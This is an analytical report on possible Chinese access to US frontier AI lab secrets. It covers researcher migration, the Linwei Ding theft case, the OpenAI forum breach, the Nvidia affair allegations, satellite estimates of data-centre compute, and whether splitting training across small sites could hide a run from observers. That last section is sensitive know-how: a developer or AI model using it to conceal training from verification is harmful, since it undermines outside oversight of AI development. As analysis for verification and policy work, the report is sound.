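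The number of people with frontier experience moving to China is small but rising. VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời Mỹ* reports that three recruitment firms told the Financial Times they had moved more than 30 AI researchers from America to China in twelve months, up from a handful the year before. A headhunter in Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* looks for candidates at Meta, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, and some of his clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley pay. Recruiters have an interest in making the market look busy, but the best-known moves are easy to confirm.

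| Researcher | Work in the United States | New position in China | Year of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Vice-president of research at Google DeepMind; helped develop Gemini | Head of research in ByteDance's AI arm | 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | Led projects on AI agents at OpenAI | Chief AI scientist at Tencent | 2025 |
| Zhou Hao | Led reinforcement learning for Gemini | Researcher at Alibaba | 2026 |

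All three would have known things their employers didn't publish. Zhou's old job is the closest to what laboratories keep secret, because reinforcement learning is central to training reasoning models. But their job titles show only what they could have known, and none of them is accused in the reports of passing on secrets. Tencent says that activity around its Hunyuan models has increased markedly since Yao arrived. What Yao learned at OpenAI could explain that, but so could a capable new boss with a large budget.

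Know-how that a returnee brings to one Chinese company can spread to others. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's foundation model team, within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

The supply of future returnees may shrink because fewer Chinese researchers go to America. A Tsinghua official told the Financial Times that about 20 percent of the university's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from 50 percent before the pandemic. A Carnegie study found that by September 2026 more elite AI researchers worked in China than in the United States (reported in Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Researchers who never leave China can't bring home an American laboratory's secrets, and China needs those secrets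 less as its own researchers improve.

### How Beijing attracts, restricts and can compel researchers

China's government has run programmes to recruit scientists abroad since 2006. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan. Universities now recruit through a national fund for young scientists overseas, job fairs and academic forums, according to The Business Times. Governments also offer housing subsidies and money for start-ups. One postdoctoral researcher in Singapore said large Chinese technology firms were offering 2 to 3 million yuan a year for technical management jobs. This recruitment is lawful in itself, and a returnee's new employer gains their know-how whether or not officials ask about it.

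China's government recruits abroad, but it has also made it harder for AI experts at home to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported that since early 2025 officials have advised leading AI experts not to visit the United States, citing national security and the risk of leaks. By May 2026 the government was restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up*.

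The case of Manus, an AI company founded in China that moved to Singapore in 2025, alarmed the industry. After reports that Meta might buy it, Chinese authorities investigated the company and reportedly barred its chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. Regulators held that Manus had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and related data abroad.

These travel limits protect Chinese secrets, but they probably also reduce what Beijing learns about US research. An engineer who can't attend a conference in San Diego won't hear what OpenAI's staff say over dinner. A researcher in California may also hesitate to return to China if they would then need permission to travel.

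Chinese law gives the state a way to obtain what company staff know. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. The duty clearly applies to a returnee with Chinese citizenship who works in Beijing.

Lawyers dispute how far the law reaches abroad. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued on behalf of Huawei that the law did not bind the company's foreign subsidiaries and their staff, and that its protections for lawful rights limited what agencies could demand. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that written limits mean little when no court will enforce them against the security agencies. The law also allows those agencies to operate outside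 China and does not explicitly exempt citizens abroad.

For a researcher in San Francisco, having parents in Shanghai may matter more than the wording of Chinese law. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a researcher who becomes an American citizen no longer has a Chinese citizen's legal duty to help the government, but officials can still put pressure on relatives. The existence of a power to demand help doesn't show that anyone has used it on a laboratory's staff.

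### Does origin predict risk?

When Meta introduced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it named were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Some Americans see numbers like these as a measure of how exposed US labs are to Chinese espionage. They argue that even if most Chinese-born staff are loyal, an intelligence service needs only one person on the right team, and that a shared language, family ties and a legal duty to cooperate give China's services more ways to approach Chinese citizens than others. Recorded Future, a security company, considers China almost certain to continue both economic espionage and the recruitment of foreign talent (*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, 2025).

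Those points justify attention to pressure and recruitment, but they don't make origin a good predictor of who will leak. Courts have convicted few AI researchers of passing secrets to China, but that is weak evidence, since undetected theft produces no convictions. The failed prosecutions are stronger evidence. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in America, across various fields, collapsed on further investigation. Even investigators with subpoenas and access to email had evidently picked many of the wrong people. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

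Excluding researchers because of their origin would also deprive American institutions of many who would otherwise stay. If those institutions had dismissed all 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample in 2019, they would have kept ten from later taking their experience to China, but lost the work of the 87 who stayed. Some of those 87 would presumably have gone to Chinese employers. In an earlier case, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, in 1955 after accusing him of communist ties, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

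Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, which favours a less confrontational foreign policy, argues that excluding Chinese students and researchers weakens America's talent base more than it harms China. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) accepts that theft is a legitimate concern but favours better security over alienating Chinese researchers. Neither source measures the two losses against each other. Still, it seems clear that exclusion would hurt US AI laboratories more than China, because the laboratories would lose people they already employ, while China would lose only a possible source of information and might gain some of those people.

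Few people need access to a model's weights or its full training recipe, so strictly vetting all of them would burden a laboratory much less than a rule covering a third of its researchers. It would also cover people whom a test of origin ignores. Such a test would not flag Hotz, an American from New Jersey who told a podcast audience how GPT-4 was built.

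## What is espionage known to have taken?

Researchers who change jobs may lawfully use what they remember, but taking files, breaking into a network or recruiting an insider to do either is espionage. By late November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that China's government had stolen a frontier laboratory's weights or an unreleased training method. In the best-documented theft, the Google engineer Linwei Ding took information that concerned data centres more than models. A judge ruled that prosecutors had not proved he meant to benefit the Chinese state.

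### What Linwei Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and had copied more than 1,000 by 2 May 2023, when he stopped. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

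The government later put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The 14,000 pages probably cover everything he copied, including material that held no trade secrets.

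Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories. Three covered the internal specifications of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, as well as the machines that house them and the software that manages them. Two covered Google's systems for graphics processors, which it buys from another company. The last two covered a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines.

A rival with these files would learn a lot about how to make thousands of chips work together as one computer for training models. But none of the seven categories covers a model's weights, its training data or the recipe for training it, so the rival wouldn't learn from them what Google's unreleased models could do or how to reproduce one.

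The engineering is still valuable because skill in running large clusters outlasts any one model. Ding saw its commercial potential, and in November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". A Chinese company would have struggled to copy the TPU itself without a factory able to make such an advanced chip, but it could have adapted some of the software and networking designs to other hardware.

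The indictment and the Justice Department's account of the trial both trace the files to accounts and devices that Ding controlled. Neither describes anything that Zhisuan built with them. Ding's lawyers told the court that Zhisuan is defunct, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

### How Google found out

To guard against theft, Google logged file transfers, compared employees' badge records with their login locations, and restricted network access for staff travelling in China. Ding avoided immediate detection by converting the material into another format before uploading it.

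In December 2023, Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google still didn't know about the earlier files or his companies. Ding resigned on 26 December.

Three days later Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Its staff then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

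Google thus took 19 months from the first upload to discover the main theft, although its logs had recorded the activity. Ding was also careless. He kept the stolen files in a Google Cloud account and advertised his new company to a group of investors. An agent who copied the same files and kept working without drawing attention might never have given Google a reason to search the logs.

### Guilty of theft, acquitted of espionage

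On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Less than seven months after that conviction, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that Google would be harmed. To prove economic espionage, they also had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it. Chhabria had let the theft convictions stand in June, finding "overwhelming evidence" that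 Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported.

The government had difficulty because most of its evidence about the Chinese state came from the last months of 2023, after the charged thefts had ended in April. In those months, Ding cited national AI policies to investors and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. Prosecutors answered that he had planned to work with the state from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023. Chhabria was unconvinced and told them they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

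In a ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found that the trial had produced no sign that Ding's Chinese associates had government ties or that Ding planned to give the secrets to officials. The judge concluded that, at most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

This is about as direct an answer as a court has given on whether a stolen laboratory secret reached Beijing, but it is narrow. The judge ruled on what prosecutors had proved about Ding's intentions and wasn't asked to trace every copy of the files. Zhisuan planned to sell to government agencies and universities, and a state customer could have benefited from a supercomputer based on Google's designs without seeing them.

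Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a $25,000 fine, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The usual sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the judge thought that too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". In August he had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Prosecutors could appeal against the acquittal but would have to meet a demanding standard, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains.

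### The break-in at OpenAI

In 2023, an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology. The intruder came closer than Ding to the information that laboratories guard most. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder took details from the discussions but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The intruder therefore got fragments of method but no model weights. The public can't tell how valuable the fragments were, because OpenAI hasn't published the messages.

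OpenAI's executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, so no agency with access to foreign intelligence could check that judgement at the time. The breach is a confirmed theft from a laboratory, but no public evidence shows that China was responsible.

The public learned of the break-in more than a year later, and only because people who knew about it talked to a newspaper reporter.

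### State operations against other targets

China's government runs agents in the United States. Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* describes how Yuance Chen, who lived in Oregon, and an associate, Liren Lai, pleaded guilty after their arrest in 2025. According to the indictment, the MSS had assigned Chen to recruit US Navy employees as spies. Lai's lawyers wrote that a person in his position "is not free to tell the MSS no". Prosecutors had evidence of instructions from an intelligence service, which they lacked against Ding, but the target was the navy rather than an AI company.

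Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, alleged in September 2026 that a Chinese research institute had been funding AI research at British universities and passing the results to the MSS. More than 100 academics may have helped without realising it. University researchers eventually publish most of their work, so this arrangement would mainly give the MSS earlier access to it and some influence over what the academics studied, but no access to a frontier laboratory's private files.

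The FBI said in October 2026 that it had seized tools that state-linked hackers had used against an American power company, airports in Japan and Poland, and two universities in Taiwan. In 2023 the FBI estimated that China-backed hackers outnumbered its own cyber staff by at least 50 to one. A European intelligence agency estimates that around 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state. Sofokleous10's *Πίσω από το σκάνδαλο Nvidia* (2026) points out that nobody has independently confirmed that number. Because it includes security work, many of these people presumably never deal with foreign technology.

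Staff numbers measure capacity, not how much anyone took from OpenAI or Google. Counts of intrusions, which security companies such as CrowdStrike publish, are a somewhat better guide, but a security company sees only the networks it monitors. Its count can rise because attackers became more active, because it gained customers or because it got better at spotting intruders. "Technology companies" is also a broad category, and a rise in attacks on them could be aimed at the few frontier laboratories or not affect those laboratories at all.

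### What is suspected and what is established in the Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang's departure as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, became public on 12 November 2026. He had admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. Khaleej Times' *US tracks Alice Huang’s contacts with China ministry during Nvidia affair* (2026) gives the most detailed account of that suspicion, citing unnamed people who know of the intelligence reports.

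| Claim | Support | Reply or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The two had an affair | Jensen Huang's own admission | He at first described ordinary dealings with a customer |
| Alice Huang was in contact with an MSS officer from spring 2025 to autumn 2026 | Unnamed people with knowledge of US intelligence reports | She didn't respond to a request for comment |
| The MSS recruited her | Suspicion among American and Singaporean officials | China's foreign ministry calls the allegation "purely unsubstantiated"; the US Justice Department had reached no conclusion by 12 November |
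| Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China | US investigators' suspicion | Megaspeed denies it; an internal Nvidia inquiry found no wrongdoing |
| Nvidia's secrets reached China | No public evidence | Nvidia's board says it has no reason to think so, and has opened an investigation |

Only the first row is established. The resignation adds little support to the other rows, because it followed a report of a separate affair with a subordinate at Nvidia. The claim about contacts is specific enough that the intelligence behind it may be good, but people outside government can't examine that intelligence. Even if the claim is accurate, contact doesn't prove that she carried out instructions. The MSS can put pressure on Chinese businesspeople, and someone who met one of its officers might have been an agent, a reluctant source or a target.

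Officials in Singapore suspect that the MSS recruited her after she had become close to Jensen Huang. If so, the relationship didn't begin as an intelligence operation, although it may have become one. Singapore's authorities said they had too little evidence to prove that she had committed offences there, but they barred her from returning. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British foreign intelligence service MI6, said "we just don't know" whether she was an agent.

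The governments involved have reasons to give slanted accounts. China routinely denies espionage and says the US spies on it. President Trump has also questioned the allegation, and he regards Jensen Huang as a valuable ally. US officials say his advisers told him about the intelligence at least twice before the story broke, but he says nobody did.

If the allegation is true, China wanted to learn about American plans for AI and hoped that Alice Huang could persuade Nvidia's chief executive to seek permission to sell China more advanced chips, according to the New York Times reporting summarised in Engadget's *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*. The second aim has little to do with seeing inside a laboratory, but the first might. Nvidia doesn't hold the weights of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but its chief executive could know how many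 chips a laboratory has ordered and when they will arrive, which would hint at when its next large training run will happen. None of the reports describes any such information reaching China.

The affair also fits a publicly stated priority. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had previously listed five missions for his ministry, and in April 2026 he added a sixth, to overcome the "blockades" that keep China from key technologies such as AI. This makes an operation against Nvidia more plausible, but it could also lead an analyst to accept a weak case too readily.

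### Claims that the laboratories are already penetrated

In 2025 Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, said on the basis of interviews that Chinese penetration of the frontier laboratories was almost certain. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon told the podcast host Patrick Bet-David that he was 90 percent sure China already had spies in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, until he resigned that September.

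Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, based his claim on conversations inside the companies about spies, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026). He said people sometimes joked about it, but he considered the matter serious. He named nobody, objected to stereotyping Chinese colleagues and said he didn't want a witch hunt. The South China Morning Post reported that he offered no evidence, according to *Anthropic前研究員警告* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

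Coxon, unlike most commentators, knows the companies from inside, but his expertise is in training models, and he acknowledged that he was no specialist in security procedures. The claim also supports his argument that the laboratories should slow down, since racing ahead gains America little if China can steal any American advance at will. Gladstone's interviews and Coxon's impressions may not be independent evidence, because both could partly reflect the same talk among laboratory staff.

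Even so, Coxon's figure of 90 percent isn't absurd, because the claim requires only one spy at each company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company has 3,000 employees and each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of working for a Chinese service. The chance of at least one spy in a given company is then 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. The chance of at least one in both is 0.95², or about 90 percent.

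If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and only 50 people at a company can reach the weights or the full training recipe, the chance that at least one of those 50 is a spy is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. The true chance would be higher, because an intelligence service wouldn't choose its targets at random. But even if there are spies at a company, showing that they can take its research at any time requires evidence about their access, and neither Coxon nor Gladstone has made such evidence public.

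### Why silence proves little

One possible reading of this record is that China has stolen little from the laboratories, since otherwise the public would have heard. How good that argument is depends on how often a theft becomes known. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that China has carried out a certain kind of theft, and let *d* be the probability that such a theft would have come to light by now. If nothing has come to light, the probability of a theft becomes

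*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent probability that China has stolen model weights, and the same probability for training methods. Stealing weights requires moving a very large amount of data, so the analyst might put the chance of discovery at 60 percent. If no theft has been discovered, the probability that China stole the weights falls to 29 percent. Someone can pass on a training trick in a conversation, so the analyst might put the chance of discovery there at only 10 percent. The probability that China stole methods then falls only to 47 percent. These inputs are guesses, but the absence of any known theft is modest evidence that China doesn't have the weights, and almost no evidence about methods.

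The known cases suggest that *d* is low. Google missed a careless insider for 19 months, and OpenAI's breach stayed out of the news for more than a year. Even when investigators find a theft, they may fail to prove who benefited, or the case may lapse. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and cannot bring the charges again (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*).

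A lack of public evidence of theft also doesn't show that China already has everything. If that lack is taken as a sign that China steals skillfully, while any known theft is taken as proof that it steals, then no evidence could count against the claim.

Some evidence counts against the idea that China has already stolen American labs' weights and methods. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of large distillation campaigns against American models. A developer that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to question Claude through thousands of accounts. If the MSS did cultivate Alice Huang to learn about American AI plans, it presumably didn't know them already. Chinese companies also still trail the American frontier by months. This gap is weaker evidence that they lack American methods, because a chip shortage could explain it even if they had every method.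 It is stronger evidence that they lack the weights, because running a model takes far less compute than training one.

All of this is stronger evidence about Chinese companies than about the Chinese state. An intelligence service that had stolen a model might use it only internally, for example to look for flaws in foreign software, and not share it with DeepSeek or Alibaba for fear of exposing its source. The companies' public models would then show no sign of the theft.

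## What can be learned by watching data centres and chips?

China's government can find the largest computers that American laboratories use without spies. The buildings are huge, some draw as much electricity as a city, and their owners need permits from local officials. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates the sites' computing power mostly from public sources and publishes the results for free. Chinese officials can read its database, and because China has its own satellites, it can do at least as much itself.

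### How to estimate a site's compute

The first step is to find the data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers follow company announcements, local news and social media, then search satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

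Analysts can then date the construction by comparing images taken over time. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse, but they show when builders clear land and put on roofs. They can also show that a company has exaggerated its progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a site in the United Arab Emirates whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

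The next step is to estimate electrical power from the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling has to match the computing. In images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, an analyst can count the fans on each cooling unit and look up what units of that size can handle. Epoch AI then calculates the IT power, meaning the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone:

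*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity.

Permits also give details that images don't show. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the generators and their capacity. The application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Many local governments put these documents online.

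In the last step, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the site's power. It infers the likely chip type from records of which company bought which chips, and assumes that a chip starts running about three months after its sale. It then divides the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, and converts the result into H100-equivalents, a common unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

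### How good the estimates are

Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 946 MW, that range is about 680 to 1,320 MW. Some errors are larger. Its researchers calculated 1,500 MW for a building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that was far too small to use that much, because they had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

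Outsiders accurately estimated the size of the first stage of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that the cooling already installed, about 200 MW, could support roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to The Decoder's *SemiAnalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. SpaceX later gave the same number in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The match is only limited evidence of what can be learned by watching alone, because Musk had been posting about the site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that Epoch AI relied partly on his posts when it reached the same figure.

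Coverage is a bigger weakness than accuracy. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 percent), up from 15 percent in November 2025. Sales records cover more chips than photographs do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, but it limits how much computing power a known company could be hiding.

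### What Chinese satellites can see

China had more than 640 commercial remote-sensing satellites in orbit in 2026, according to Chinese state media figures in a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Chang Guang Satellite Technology runs more than 150 of them as the Jilin-1 network. State media say the network can photograph any place up to 40 times a day, far more often than is needed to follow construction. The Wire China (2026) reports that the Chinese government owns 28 percent of Chang Guang, which began as part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

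Jilin-1's images have a resolution finer than one metre, according to New Space Economy. That is good enough to follow construction but perhaps not to count cooling fans. Western companies sell sharper images, and some appear to reach Chinese firms. MizarVision, a Hangzhou company that publishes the positions of American warships, has said it uses both Western and Chinese commercial suppliers, according to Pekingnology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that another Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, also tracks American forces.

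These reports concern aircraft carriers and bombers, and none describes anyone in China surveying American data centres. But an analyst who can track a moving ship would find it easy to observe a data centre in Memphis, especially since Epoch AI publishes its location.

### What could Colossus 2 train?

Epoch AI put Colossus 2's IT power at about 946 MW in September 2026. An outsider who knew nothing else about the site could borrow a figure for power per chip from its older neighbour, Colossus 1, where about 200,000 H100-class chips used about 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts each:

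*946,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 630,000 chips*

Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, a large training run achieves only part of that, say 35 percent. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a run that used the whole site would reach:

*630,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP*

That is 3.4 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, the model with the most training compute in Epoch AI's published estimates as of September 2025. Developers have probably trained models with more compute since then.

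The figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip is slightly too high. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) also counts about 30,000 newer chips at Colossus 1, and the 300 MW probably includes power for cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the run's estimated compute rises to 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP.

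Newer chips change the result more. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the S-1 lists two clusters of 110,000 chips each and an expansion of at least 220,000. The site would hold about 440,000 chips, fewer than the simple estimate, but each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, and Epoch AI puts the total at 1.112 million H100-equivalents. It also believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the simple estimate.

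| Assumption, with 35 percent use for 90 days | Training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 630,000 H100-class chips | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.4 |
| 1.112 million H100-equivalents | 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 6 |
| 1.112 million H100-equivalents, 8-bit numbers | 6.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 12 |

All three rows assume that one developer had the whole site for three months. Epoch AI lists three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter Measured AI, adds a fourth, Reflection AI. If one developer had a third of the site, the simple estimate would fall to about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 4's training compute. So an outsider with a good estimate of the building's power could still be wrong by a factor of ten about the size of a training run inside it.

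### What the buildings don't reveal

From above, a data centre that is training a model looks the same as one that is answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that its figures show how much power a site can draw, not how much it does draw, and that one site can run many jobs at once. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI and computing power, argued that even the number of chips and their power use were hard to work out from images. Epoch AI's later results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power.

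SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its heat images show when a site starts to operate, often days or weeks before any announcement. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the heat doesn't show what the computers are doing. Electricity readings might be a better clue to that. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that demand is fairly predictable during training and fluctuates more when a data centre is serving customers or doing research. An observer would need detailed readings from the site or its utility, which permits and photographs don't supply.

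Knowing who owns a data centre can also mislead an analyst about who uses it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. An analyst who assumed that SpaceXAI used those chips would have overestimated its computing power and underestimated Anthropic's. Laboratories often keep their rental deals secret. Even for a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use as speculative.

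The method is even harder to detect. OpenAI developed o1 for ten months or more before releasing it. Developers train such reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that reach a correct answer. Much of the computing goes into generating those attempts, and a model does the same kind of work when it serves customers. Even an observer who could measure the activity inside the building might have mistaken this training for ordinary use, and the outside of the building would have shown no sign of the method. More recently, according to Measured AI, Cursor used reinforcement learning to train its Composer model at Colossus 2, a site it shared with other companies.

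The amount of compute also doesn't show how good the resulting model is. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, written before Google released Gemini 2, judged that Google had more computing power than OpenAI and Anthropic but weaker models, because it was behind on training data, reinforcement learning and model design. Better algorithms also make the same site more useful over time. And a training run needs the same buildings whether it succeeds or the company later cancels the product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

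An outsider who knows roughly how much compute a site has can estimate the largest training run possible there, but can't reliably predict from that what the model will do.

### Could a laboratory hide a large run?

A laboratory could try to avoid notice by dividing a training run among several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) defines distributed training as training across distant pools of compute under one coordinator, and names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Developers usually train this way because no single site has enough electricity, not to keep the run secret.

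In the simplest version, each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of data. The sites then exchange their proposed corrections to the weights, combine them, update every copy and start on the next batch. The exchange has to be quick, or expensive chips will sit idle.

Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites have 10 gigawatts of computing in total and are linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters (weights), and each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process. To add no more than 5 percent to the training time, the sites must finish each exchange of data in about 240 milliseconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the parameters at 16 bits each over a link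 that carries 6 × 10^15 bits a second takes another 192 milliseconds. The total is about 216 milliseconds, just inside the limit. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

Spreading a run across sites is therefore feasible, but it wouldn't hide much in this example because every site would use at least 300 MW. An observer would still see 23 large data centres and would miss only the fact that they were working together. Even that might become known, because the fibre linking them would cross several states and need permits in each.

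To really hide a training run, a laboratory would have to use small sites, and experts disagree about how small. Koopmanschap and Barten accept an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone can identify even a very large data centre unless analysts know roughly where to look. The size limit determines how many sites a laboratory would need. According to the middle row of the table, a 90-day run the size of Grok 4 would need about 156 MW of Colossus 2's chips, which could fit into two sites just under 100 MW or 16 sites just under 10 MW. A run that used all of Colossus 2's capacity would need ten of the larger sites or 95 of the smaller ones.

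A known laboratory that bought hundreds of thousands of chips would appear in sales records even if nobody found the buildings that housed them. Suppliers of specialised equipment might also reveal a project, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In America, companies mostly announce their giant sites rather than hide them, to attract investors and customers.

A laboratory that only wanted to hide a training run from Beijing would find it easier to do the training at a well-known site that also serves customers. An observer would know the building, its power supply and perhaps its chips, but would not detect the run.

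### How early is the warning?

A construction site gives much earlier notice than a finished model. Land clearing at Colossus 2 had begun by 28 February 2025. Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to about 19 October, nearly eight months later, and the 946 MW stage to mid-June 2026, fifteen and a half months after the clearing. Assuming a 90-day training run, an observer who noticed the clearing would have had about 11 months before anyone could finish training a model on the first cluster, and about 18 months before anyone could do so using the whole site.

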